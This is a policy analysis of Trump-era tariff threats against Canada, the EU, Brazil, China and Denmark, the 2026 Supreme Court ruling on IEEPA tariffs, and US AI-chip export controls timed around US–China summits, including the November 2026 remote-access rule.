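| Canada, June 2025 | Drop a tax on technology companies | A new tariff, to be announced within a week | Canada dropped the tax in two days, but a higher tariff came in August |
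| European Union, July 2025 | A trade deal | 30% from 1 August | Deal on 27 July with a 15% tariff |
| Brazil, July 2025 | End the trial of Jair Bolsonaro | 50% from 1 August | Brazil refused, and the tariff took effect on 6 August with many exemptions |
| China, October 2025 | Withdraw new controls on rare earths | An extra 100% from 1 November | Both sides suspended their newest measures on 30 October |
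| Denmark and seven other European countries, January 2026 | The sale of Greenland | 10% from 1 February, 25% from 1 June | Denmark refused, and Trump withdrew the threat within a week |

All five threats were public and fairly specific, so publicity can't explain why Canada gave in and Brazil didn't. The demands explain more, since Canada had to give up a tax it hadn't started collecting, while Denmark would have had to sell territory.

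### The European Union and Canada

The EU already faced a 10% tariff on most of its exports to the United States, and much more on cars, when Trump announced the 30% rate on 12 July 2025. It had prepared retaliation against about €93 billion of American goods but held it back. On 27 July the two sides agreed on a 15% ceiling for most goods, including cars. The EU promised to abolish its tariffs on American industrial products and said Europeans would buy $750 billion of American energy and invest $600 billion in the United States by the end of Trump's term.

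The EU had earlier proposed that both sides drop their industrial tariffs to zero, so accepting 15% was a real concession. But because the EU still faced half of the threatened 30% tariff after it complied, its incentive to concede was to avoid only the other 15 percentage points.

What Washington received beyond the tariff is harder to judge. The energy pledge implied buying roughly three times as much each year as in 2024, but the European Commission can't order companies to buy gas. *Did Trump's Tariffs Achieve Trump's Goals?*, written by an economist for Platypus Economics, calls the arrangement a promise to make future promises. It also notes that South Korea's deal was presented as opening a market that an older agreement had already opened to most American manufactured goods. Lincicome (2026) is similarly critical in *Trump's Vaunted 'Trade Deals' Are Much Less than Meet the Eye*,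 published by the free-market Cato Institute.

Supporters of the tariffs point to the deals signed, while critics ask what those deals changed. Commonplace's *Liberation Day, One Year Later* credits tariff leverage with nine signed trade agreements, from Malaysia to Ecuador, and says that these and the framework deals together cover most US trade.

The first deadline produced few deals. In April 2025, Trump paused his country-by-country tariffs for 90 days, and his adviser Peter Navarro predicted 90 deals in that time. There were two when the pause was due to end, according to PBS News' *Trump's tariff blitz produces few trade deals but lots of uncertainty* (2025). Most of the other deals came after Trump set new rates for each country, and many came after those rates took effect in August. This resembles Morgan and Kobayashi's finding that sanctions imposed after a failed threat succeeded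 more often than the threats did.

Canada's concession restarted trade talks but did not prevent higher tariffs. On 27 June 2025 Trump broke off the talks over Canada's tax on large technology companies. Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due, and the talks resumed. On 1 August Trump raised his main tariff on Canadian goods from 25% to 35%, although goods that met the rules of the North American trade agreement, the USMCA, remained exempt. The next summer he declined to renew that agreement and announced 50% tariffs on some Canadian goods, including ones it would have protected, as Mondaq's *Canada Trade* (2026) describes. Other governments that saw this had reason to raise their estimates of *q* or *f*.

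### Brazil and the trial of Jair Bolsonaro

On 9 July 2025 Trump published a letter to Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, that tied a 50% tariff to the trial of Lula's predecessor, Jair Bolsonaro. Prosecutors had charged Bolsonaro with trying to overturn his defeat in the 2022 election. Trump wrote that the trial "should end IMMEDIATELY" (Fortune, 2025). The United States ran a trade surplus with Brazil (Michigan Public, *Brazil's Lula warns of 50% tariffs on U.S. goods*, 2025), so a trade deficit could hardly justify the tariff.

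Lula threatened matching tariffs and called the letter "unacceptable blackmail" in a televised speech, but his government said it was still committed to negotiations. He had no lawful way to stop the case, which was before Brazil's Supreme Court, so he couldn't have met the main demand even under a higher tariff.

Trump carried out most of the threat. An order of 30 July raised the existing 10% tariff by 40 percentage points, starting on 6 August, but spared civilian aircraft, energy products and some farm goods, according to EY (2025). The court convicted Bolsonaro in September and sentenced him to more than 27 years in prison. In November, when Americans were complaining about the cost of food, Trump removed the extra tariff from Brazilian coffee, beef and other products.

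The exemptions weakened the threat by lowering *c* for some of the Brazilian industries best able to lobby Lula and by showing which imports Washington was unwilling to make more expensive. They also made the tariff partly tolerable for Brazil, which couldn't meet Washington's demand.

### The Greenland threat

In mid-January 2026 Danish and Greenlandic ministers met Vice President Vance in Washington and agreed to set up a working group on Greenland. Three days later Trump announced tariffs on Denmark and seven other European countries that had sent soldiers to the island. He said the tariffs would stay until the United States had a deal to buy Greenland.

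European governments discussed using the retaliatory measures they had shelved the previous summer. Trump dropped the threat on 21 January after meeting NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, in Davos. He announced the framework of an agreement, although Denmark had not agreed to sell anything. NDTV reported that he promised more details, which might not come for weeks.

Josh Lipsky of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told NDTV that the Europeans "stood firm" and had prepared a package of retaliation. American stocks and government bonds had also fallen sharply early that week, and they recovered after the announcement. European resistance, the market fall or opposition within Trump's own party could explain the retreat. Trump may also have got something he valued in the framework, although it wasn't what he had demanded.

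Many of the same governments had accepted a worse trade relationship the previous July under threat of a 30% tariff, but they refused to consider transferring Greenland under threat of a 10% tariff. The smaller penalty partly explains the refusal, but it's hard to believe that a 30% threat would have made them agree.

The threat over Greenland also held up a concession Washington had already won. The EU had promised tariff cuts in July, but the European Parliament still had to approve them, and it suspended its work on them in response to the threat.

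### The United States and China, from April to Busan

China could do serious damage in return for Trump's tariffs. Trump imposed a 10% tariff on Chinese goods in February 2025 and another 10% in March, both over the trade in fentanyl, a synthetic opioid. On 2 April he announced a further 34%. China matched it, Trump raised his rate, and within ten days the new American tariffs had reached 145% and the Chinese ones 125%. China also began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, electronics and weapons.

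With tariffs at 145% on Chinese goods and 125% on American ones, most trade between the United States and China made no commercial sense. In Geneva on 12 May 2025, each side cut its tariffs by 115 percentage points, to 30% on Chinese goods and 10% on American ones. Part of the reduction was only a 90-day suspension. The two governments then disagreed over whether China was issuing rare-earth licences quickly enough, reached another understanding in London in June, and later extended the truce to 10 November.

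Trump and Xi were due to meet in South Korea at the end of October. On 29 September, Washington issued the affiliates rule, which placed export restrictions on companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. The rule combined the stakes of different blacklisted firms, so a company owned 30% by one and 25% by another would have fallen under it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

China replied on 9 October with much wider controls on rare earths. The most far-reaching part, due to start on 1 December, would have required foreign companies to get Chinese permission to export some products made outside China that contained even tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths. The next day Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff and new controls on software, and said there seemed to be no reason to meet Xi. The S&P 500 share index fell 2.7%.

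Trump and Xi still met in Busan on 30 October, after negotiators had settled the outline of a deal in Kuala Lumpur. Trump dropped the threatened 100% tariff. China suspended its October export controls for a year, and the United States suspended its affiliates rule, which had been in force for six weeks.

This was easier because the 100% tariff and the widest Chinese controls were both due to start after the summit, so the leaders could cancel them before their own companies had paid anything. The affiliates rule also became part of the bargain, although it was already in force and contained no demand on China, since Washington had presented it as closing a loophole.

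### What each side gained at Busan

If the two governments had only withdrawn their newest measures, they would have ended up where they were on 28 September. They went a little further than that:

| | 28 September 2025 | After the Busan truce |
|---|---|---|
| New US tariffs on Chinese goods since January 2025 | 30% | 20% |
| China's general tariff on US goods | 10% | 10% |
| US affiliates rule | Did not exist | Suspended for a year |
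| China's October rare-earth controls | Did not exist | Suspended for a year |
| China's ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | In force | Suspended for about a year |
| Chinese purchases of US soybeans | Almost none | 25 million tonnes a year promised |

China gained a 10-point cut in the fentanyl tariff, and the United States gained soybean sales and easier access to minerals. According to the National Law Review (2025), China was also to issue general licences for rare earths and several other materials, which in effect removed some controls dating from 2023. China therefore conceded more than the removal of a new threat.

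Most of these gains still came from undoing earlier moves. China had boycotted American soybeans because of the trade war, and the 25 million tonnes a year it promised to buy was slightly less than it had bought in 2024. China had banned the mineral exports in December 2024 in retaliation for American limits on chips. Each country had worse access to the other's market than in January 2025.

The United States imposed a 20% fentanyl tariff on Chinese goods to win cooperation against drug trafficking. Vanda Felbab-Brown, writing for Brookings (2026), says that China's offer in October 2025 essentially repeated what it had promised the Biden administration. Chinese traders could still sell unregulated ingredients to Mexican cartels. If she is right, the United States halved the tariff in return for commitments China had already made.

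She thinks China outmanoeuvred the United States by combining its own tariffs with the soybean boycott and limits on rare earths. In a column for GZERO Media, Ian Bremmer, who runs the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, also says Trump backed down after effective Chinese retaliation. That seems right about the 145% tariff and the 100% threat, but China didn't win everything, since it accepted an American tariff twice as high as its own.

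The October exchange resembles Leventoğlu and Tarar's dilemma, since each side's new measure largely cancelled out the other's. Yet either government might have done worse if it had not acted. If China had not responded to the affiliates rule, Washington would have had little reason to suspend it. Some of China's preparations for the October controls must have taken longer than ten days, so China may have wanted the controls as a bargaining chip regardless of what Washington did.

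The United States and China have mostly kept the truce. On 23 September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced its extension to 10 January 2027. He said China was meeting its soybean commitment but falling short on other farm products, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). In November US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer was still asking for "concrete actions" on farm purchases and rare earths, according to The Business Times' *China extends pause on 24% US tariffs to January, keeps 10% rate* (2026). China then extended its suspension of the minerals ban, but only until 27 January, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Because these extensions are short, both sides still face the threat of renewed restrictions.

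The two governments' talks also went beyond repairing earlier damage. At their September 2026 summit, they agreed to negotiate tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods and reached a deal on American coal for 2027 and 2028, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026). These agreements came during a truce, when neither side had just announced a new penalty, but the suspended penalties may still have contributed to them.

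### How often does Trump carry out a threat?

Nicole Gorton-Caratelli and Chris Kennedy of Bloomberg Economics reviewed 49 tariff threats and new trade investigations dating from Trump's election in November 2024 to late January 2026. Treasury & Risk (2026) reported that he had followed through on about a quarter of them. He had withdrawn or not yet imposed about 43%, and the rest fell somewhere in between.

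In Morgan and Kobayashi's data, senders went on to impose sanctions after about 46% of threats, so the Bloomberg count's figure of a quarter looks low. But the Bloomberg count mixes threats with investigations, and some of the threats were only weeks old. More importantly, it doesn't separate threats that succeeded, which Trump withdrew because the target conceded, from failed bluffs that he withdrew because markets fell. A target deciding whether to refuse would want to know what happened to the governments that refused, which the overall rate doesn't show.

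Gorton-Caratelli and Kennedy found that Trump tended to retreat from his most attention-grabbing threats, those that would have raised the average US tariff drastically or endangered the truce with China. A bigger threat can therefore put less pressure on the target, because it is less likely to be carried out. Suppose a modest tariff would cost a country $10 billion and has a 50% chance of coming into force, while a huge one would cost it $40 billion but has only a 10% chance. The expected cost of refusing is $5 billion under the first threat and $4 billion under the second.

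By January 2026 investors and executives had "mostly shrugged off" the latest tariff threats, according to Treasury & Risk, though this is a journalist's description, not a measurement. Stocks and bonds fell that month after the threats over Greenland, so investors didn't treat every threat as empty. Foreign governments couldn't safely do that either, because many of the threats made in 2025 had become tariffs, as Fortune (2025) noted in a review of those that hadn't.

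If investors are sure that Trump will retreat, they might not sell, which would remove one of his reasons to retreat. It is therefore risky for a target to treat calm markets as evidence that a threat is a bluff.

### How did the public react in the target countries?

The clearest political reaction was in Canada. At the start of 2025 the governing Liberal Party trailed the Conservatives by more than 20 points in the polls. After months of tariff threats and talk of making Canada the 51st state, the Liberals won the election of 28 April. They had also replaced an unpopular prime minister, Justin Trudeau, with Mark Carney, so the tariffs were not the only reason they won. Carney had campaigned on standing up to Trump, but he dropped the technology tax two months after the election, so public anger doesn't always stop a government from conceding, at least on something few voters care about.

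In a July 2025 Quaest poll, 72% of Brazilians said Trump was wrong to impose the tariff over Bolsonaro's treatment. Lula's approval rose from 40% in the previous poll to 43%, then to 46% in August. Food prices were easing at the same time, which may account for some of the rise, but refusing Trump's demand did Lula no visible harm. *h* might have been larger for him than for most leaders, because he had called the threat blackmail on national television.

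The EU did concede. That autumn, a Cluster17 poll for the journal *Le Grand Continent* asked people in the EU's five largest countries about the deal. About three-quarters thought it mainly benefited the American economy, and 52% chose humiliation as their main feeling about it. European leaders had already accepted the deal, partly because they needed American support for Ukraine. The poll is therefore more a measure of the political damage they suffered afterwards than of an obstacle to conceding.

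In the best-known poll, taken in January 2025, a year before the tariff threat, 85% of Greenlanders said they didn't want to join the United States. The threat therefore didn't create this opposition, which would have made a quiet offer fail too. None of these polls can separate the effect of a tariff threat from the effect of the demand attached to it. That would take an experiment like Gottfried and Trager's, with the same demand made in different tones.

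### What the Supreme Court changed

Trump based his 2025 country-wide tariffs on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which let him act immediately after declaring an emergency. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the act gives the president no power to impose tariffs. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Court distinguished the power to regulate imports, which the act grants, from the power to tax, which belongs to Congress.

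Kari Heerman, another of the Brookings scholars, wrote that this removed the president's most immediate tool for using tariffs as a geopolitical threat. The two Brazilian tariffs show the difference in speed. The IEEPA tariff came 28 days after Trump's letter. The US trade representative's office opened a separate investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 six days after the letter. That investigation led to a 25% tariff on some goods on 20 July 2026, just over a year after it opened.

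Tariff threats over matters unrelated to trade were probably weakened the most. Section 301 requires a finding that a foreign practice is unreasonable or discriminatory and burdens American commerce. A criminal trial or the ownership of Greenland seems unlikely to meet that standard.

The president still had some faster ways to impose tariffs. He replaced the lost tariffs almost at once with a 10% tariff under another part of the 1974 act. That tariff can last only 150 days without a vote in Congress. When it expired in July, he imposed double-digit tariffs on dozens of countries, according to WTOP News' *Trump imposes double-digit tariffs on dozens of countries* (2026). He also gave only 30 days' notice of the 50% tariffs on Canadian goods, using a 1930 law that no president had used before.

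The ruling also tested the 2025 deals. It removed much of the penalty that had produced them, so any government that had conceded only out of fear now had a reason to reconsider. The European Parliament again suspended its work on the promised tariff cuts. But Daniel Hamilton, also at Brookings, said the prevailing mood in Europe was to wait out the disruption, because the EU still needed American help over Ukraine and expected new tariffs under other laws.

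As expected, the US trade representative's office proposed Section 301 tariffs on 14 economies on 25 November 2026, at rates between 15% and 35%. Most are the same as the old IEEPA rates or slightly lower, according to the law firm Hunton's *USTR's New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs* (2026). The firm also considers their legal basis more durable. Hearings begin on 25 January 2027, so the duties are unlikely to take effect before February or March, according to Marketplace's *White House announces new tariffs on China, EU, and more* (2026). The administration went ahead even though Republicans had just lost both houses of Congress in an election where voters were unhappy about the economy, so a target that had counted on American voters to stop the tariffs would have been wrong.

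These proposals set out the reward for cooperating more clearly than the 2025 letters did. India faces 25%, or 17% if it reaches a satisfactory agreement, and Singapore faces 20% or 10%. National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) explains that 11 economies also face a higher rate if Washington finds their commitments or consultations unsatisfactory. The EU faces 15% or 20%. This 5-point difference, compared with 15 points in July 2025, may make the threat more believable than the earlier one, but it gives the EU less reason to yield.

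A written agreement can still leave a country unsure whether more demands will follow. Vietnam reached a framework deal in 2025, and its exports faced a 20% tariff. They now face a 35% tariff unless Vietnam concludes another agreement, which would return the rate to 20%.

After talks with Brazil in August and September 2026, Greer's office also proposed a 10% tariff on Brazilian aircraft, which Washington had spared until then, and higher duties on sugar. Sugar imported above the quota would face a duty of $0.44 to $0.60 per kilogram, according to The Rio Times' *US Weighs Higher Tariffs on Brazilian Sugar* (2026). Greer said Brazil had made no meaningful progress and that the tariffs were "intended to help bring Brazil to the table". Brazil replied that it would "not yield to this kind of threat", according to The Rio Times' *Brazil Sees Big Tech Motive in US Jet Tariff* (2026). Brazil also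 said it was still waiting for the terms of reference for a deal that American negotiators had promised on 31 August to send.

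## What happened when Washington announced chip restrictions before talks with Beijing?

Unlike Trump's tariff threats, American restrictions on AI chips usually haven't come with a demand, even when Washington issued them days before talks with Beijing. The table lists the main cases since 2024, along with the talks of September 2026, when the United States kept its existing chip controls out of the discussion.

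| American measure | Talks that followed | Gap | What the talks produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's suppliers lose licences (7 May 2024), tariffs rise (14 May) | AI dialogue in Geneva, 14 May 2024 | A week for the licences, none for the tariffs | No agreement |
| Order to stop shipping AI chips made in Taiwan to Chinese customers (from 11 November 2024) | Summit in Lima, 16 November 2024 | Five days | Agreement on human control of nuclear weapons |
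| Licence required for Nvidia's H20 chip (9 April 2025) | Trade talks in Geneva, 10–11 May 2025 | A month | Tariff cuts, nothing public on chips |
| Warning about Huawei's Ascend chips (13 May 2025) | Trade talks in London, 9–10 June 2025 | Four weeks | A trade framework, and H20 sales allowed again in July |
| Existing controls kept out of the talks | New York, 20 September 2026, and Washington, 24–26 September | Not applicable | AI incident channel and dialogue |
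| Rule on remote access to chips (16 November 2026) | Summit in Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Three days | Statements on human control of AI |

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

On 7 May 2024 the Commerce Department confirmed that it had revoked some licences for exports to Huawei, the Chinese company that makes telecoms equipment, phones and AI chips. Intel and Qualcomm had used the licences to supply the company with chips for laptops and phones. On 14 May American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first talks devoted to AI. The same day, President Joe Biden announced higher tariffs on about $18 billion of Chinese goods, including a rise from 25% to 50% on semiconductors.

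Washington announced the chip restrictions because Huawei had just launched a laptop with a new Intel processor, which angered Republicans in Congress. The tariffs resulted from a legally required review of duties dating from 2018. Neither measure came with a demand about AI.

Afterwards the White House said its delegation had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese side said it had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (The Korea Times, 2026) cites former Biden officials as saying that the Chinese delegation tied progress on AI safety to the removal of chip controls. But the main controls dated from October 2022, so the delegation would probably have made the same link without that week's measures.

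The dialogue had no second round before Biden left office. But when Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Less than a week earlier, Reuters had reported that the United States had ordered the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to stop shipping advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. The Commerce Department had sent the order to TSMC by letter and made no announcement, so Chinese leaders could agree to the Lima statement without seeming to respond to a public challenge. They may also have agreed to the wording well before the letter was sent.

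### The H20 and the Ascend warning, 2025

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, that it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip in China. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with earlier American limits. It disclosed the requirement on 15 April and expected charges of up to $5.5 billion. The two countries were raising tariffs on each other almost daily at the time, and no one had yet scheduled the trade talks that opened in Geneva a month later.

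Those talks produced large tariff cuts, which the governments announced on 12 May. The next day the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world risked breaking US export controls. It said Huawei had probably made the chips with American technology and without a licence. The bureau soon removed the phrase "anywhere in the world" from its announcement. China's commerce ministry still accused Washington of undermining what the two sides had agreed in Geneva, and on 21 May it threatened legal action against anyone who followed the guidance.

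American officials could say they were only explaining an existing rule, but to Beijing it looked like a new penalty one day after a deal. That gives a target reason to raise *q*, its estimate of the chance that it will be punished even if it makes concessions.

In late May Washington also restricted sales of chip-design software, while American companies complained that China was slow to license rare-earth exports. Washington lifted the software restrictions in early July, after the London talks in June. On 14 July Nvidia said the government had assured it of licences for the H20.

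American officials gave conflicting accounts of whether the H20 had been part of a bargain. In June Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the United States had not traded chips for rare earths. In July he said Washington had used the H20 controls as a negotiating chip in Geneva and London, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also linked the H20's return to the rare-earths deal. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had meanwhile lobbied Trump in person, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

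If Bessent's July account is right, Washington imposed a chip control on security grounds and traded it away three months later. Chinese officials would have good reason to doubt future U.S. claims that a chip control was not negotiable. They would also have learned that restricting rare earth exports could get a control lifted.

China turned out to have little interest in the H20. On 31 July its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip, and officials discouraged companies from buying it. Trump said on 8 December 2025 that he would allow sales to China of a more powerful chip, the H200, and BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced case-by-case licensing on 13 January. The Korea Times reports that Beijing again resisted, then let a few companies buy limited quantities. The delay left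 Nvidia with unsold stock and a $400 million charge.

This makes permission to buy second-tier chips a weak reward, even if China still wanted American computing power. Beijing could keep the H200 out to protect the market for Huawei's chips while Chinese AI companies rented Nvidia's best chips in Malaysia or Thailand, which was still legal.

### September 2026: controls off the table

On 31 May 2026, about two weeks after Trump visited Beijing, the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that companies needed a licence to sell advanced chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Trump's officials disagreed about whether the loophole had ever existed.

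The next talks on AI took place on 20 September in New York, where Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng. The Americans proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Stanciuc (2026) reported the next day, in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, that Greer said the talks excluded controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal.

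Within a week, Beijing accepted something close to what Washington wanted. Xi came to Washington for a three-day summit, and on 26 September the two governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups the summit set up. China's foreign ministry listed eight results, including a dialogue on AI risks, and left out its usual complaint about American technology restrictions.

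This was a marked change from 2024. Xi used to raise export controls regularly with Biden, Kyle Chan of Brookings told the South China Morning Post in an article republished by The Korea Times. Chan attributes the new silence to China's confidence in its own chips. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers such as Huawei and Cambricon to take nearly 80% of China's AI server market in 2026, and the foreign share to fall from 34% to 21%.

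Paul Triolo, a technology policy adviser at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, offers another explanation. He thinks neither government wanted to acknowledge progress on chips because people at home might see it as a concession. If he is right, both governments faced the political cost of yielding (*h*), and the public record may leave out some of what they discussed. Triolo thinks Beijing probably also asked for assurances against new controls. Nobody has reported whether it got any.

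Washington also refused to discuss chip controls, one of China's oldest grievances, in the talks. China agreed to the channel and the dialogue even though most of the 2022 controls were still in force. So existing controls didn't prevent a modest agreement on AI, at least when neither side drew attention to them.

### What the November rule does

Eight weeks later Washington drew much attention to them. The Bureau of Industry and Security dated its announcement of the new rule 15 November, but according to Morrison Foerster, the bureau filed the rule for public inspection on 16 November.

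In its announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security mentioned only closing a loophole. The aim in the rule's text, which Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes, is more pointed, namely to stop some foreign actors from using computing power built on American technology "to threaten U.S. national security and foreign policy interests".

A supplier now needs an American licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will give Chinese companies access to a large amount of computing power. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (The National Law Review, 2026) puts the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's operations per second with the size of the numbers it handles. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, or about 330 of its more advanced ones. The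 largest training runs use many thousands of chips, so a Chinese company could still rent enough abroad to run a modest service but not to train a leading model. It can't easily split the work between sites either, because linked data centres count as one.

The same restriction covers companies based in other countries under American arms embargoes, such as Russia and Iran. It doesn't apply to the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

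The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". US-headquartered companies are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Commerce can add countries to the list. The rule's clearest conditional threat concerns third countries rather than China. Commerce said it would watch for governments that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions or blacklisting, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

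The rule took effect on the day of the summit, but much of the damage to Chinese companies will come later. Data centres that already rent them more computing power than the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Commerce is also accepting comments until 19 January, so Washington could still soften the rule before much of the damage occurs.

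The rule could substantially reduce China's access to advanced computing power. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of that power would come from rented data centres abroad, and another 7% from smuggled chips. How much of this China loses depends on enforcement by the Commerce Department, which had resisted the rule.

### A divided cabinet

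Officials had been arguing about remote access for months, and the House of Representatives passed a bill on it in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. The bureau had previously advised that renting out computing power didn't count as an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

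Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Greer wanted the rule, while Lutnick favoured a lighter approach. The Los Angeles Times reported that Bessent prevailed only hours before he left for Asia with Trump. The Commerce Department's press release oddly describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads the phrase as a sign of the disagreement.

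A scandal at Nvidia was probably the immediate trigger for the rule. Shortly before it came out, Jensen Huang admitted to an affair with a businesswoman whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence, and resigned. China rejects the allegation. The woman had worked at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American authorities were investigating for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to China. Earlier in November, Bessent had confronted Lutnick in the White House Situation Room over his department's reluctance to treat Megaspeed as a security threat, according to CNN reporting relayed in Republic World's *US Tightens AI Chip Export Rules Ahead Of Trump-Xi Meeting*. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, said the controversy around Huang had driven the rule (VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*).

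If Doshi is right, Washington didn't time the rule to gain leverage in Shenzhen. Trump seemed uneasy about the timing. He told reporters on the day of the announcement, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there." He said one of his two secretaries wanted to be friendly with China and the other wanted a "blow-up", and that he understood both.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, did present the rule as a signal. He said in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that it "sends a message to the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party. Chinese officials therefore heard three different descriptions of the rule from the Commerce Department, Congress and the president.

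If the rule came from Bessent and not from Trump, it was weak evidence of how far Trump would go in a confrontation. But it might also mean that Trump could no longer hold back the officials who wanted tougher controls, in which case more controls would follow whatever China did. In a syndicated article that NDTV republished, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said that this worry gave Beijing an incentive to stay close to Trump, because "things could get worse".

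### China's warning and the Shenzhen summit

On 17 November China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted with the chip curbs. It asked for talks and said the curbs went against what the two leaders had agreed and endangered global chip supplies (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs*). The foreign ministry added that the United States was interfering in China's trade with other countries.

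Washington went ahead with the restrictions, and the rule took effect two days later. China held the summit as planned. Some American officials had predicted that Beijing would avoid tension during the meeting by waiting until after the visit to respond.

Trump and Xi talked for an afternoon at a state guesthouse on 19 November and stayed for an unplanned lunch that kept Vladimir Putin waiting. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called it the friendliest of their three meetings that year. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, neither Trump's opening remarks nor the Chinese readout mentioned chips. Xi said that differences the two sides couldn't yet resolve "should be managed in a constructive way". *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that evening that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open.

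The leaders set no starting date for the tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods that they had discussed in September. William Yang of the International Crisis Group doubted that officials had settled many details of the trade board that is supposed to handle the cuts. Trump asked Xi to buy more from American farmers, and their governments agreed to draw up an "action plan" for stable relations.

Trump told Fox News that the United States might let China buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. He didn't ask for anything in return, and Bessent said afterwards that he expected no change in policy on Nvidia's exports.

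### Two accounts of what the leaders said about AI

On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. He gave a narrower version in the same interview, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as Reuters reported.

The official Chinese readouts quote Xi as saying that the two countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control". They also mention more cooperation on AI in general. CNA's account of the readouts does not mention military operations. The White House had not published its own readout when Bessent spoke.

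The two accounts are compatible, because keeping AI under human control everywhere would cover military operations. But Xi's sentence commits China to much less that others could verify, because it doesn't define control. Bessent also didn't define a "major" operation or say whether a human must approve each strike or only the start of a campaign. Neither account mentions inspections, exchanges of information or a date for further talks.

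It is also hard to find a concession in either version, because neither government seems to have given up a position it had been defending. China had already called for human control over weapons in a 2021 position paper on military AI, and a Pentagon directive updated in 2023 requires human judgment over the use of force. The Lima statement covered nuclear weapons, and Bessent's version would extend that principle to conventional war, which matters if both governments mean it.

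The two governments had also planned more detailed talks before the summit. Bessent was due to meet He Lifeng in Shenzhen to discuss safety protocols, standards for testing advanced models and an emergency line. No agreement on any of these appeared in later accounts. An official had said Bessent would raise the Nvidia affair with the Chinese, but he later said that Huang hadn't come up, Mint reported.

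### Minerals, aircraft and Huang's return

China's first chance to retaliate came within days. Its suspension of the ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was about to expire, and Beijing could have hurt American manufacturers by letting it lapse without an announcement. On 24 November, it extended the suspension from 28 November to 27 January 2027 but kept a separate ban on exports for American military use, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

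Soon afterwards, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing aircraft, which helped meet a pledge from the May summit. Nvidia had just brought Huang back as chief executive after Trump lobbied for him. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) found no evidence that these events were connected. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thought China had probably planned the extension before Huang returned, but may have announced it early to send Trump a message.

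Washington had also extended its own suspension of the affiliates rule, according to PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges*. China may therefore have been matching that extension with its own and treating the chip rule as a separate dispute. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University described Beijing's approach in much the same way, and said Beijing kept a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington went further.

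The extension was a sign of restraint more than a concession, because China only continued something it was already doing. It was also for two months, down from a year. Triolo had predicted in September that China would answer any new chip control with tighter limits on rare earths. China hadn't done so by early December, though it had never said when its countermeasures would come.

### Preparing for Miami

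Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Washington has cut back the rest of the G20 agenda. As early as July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported that American officials were treating the summit mainly as a setting for that meeting.

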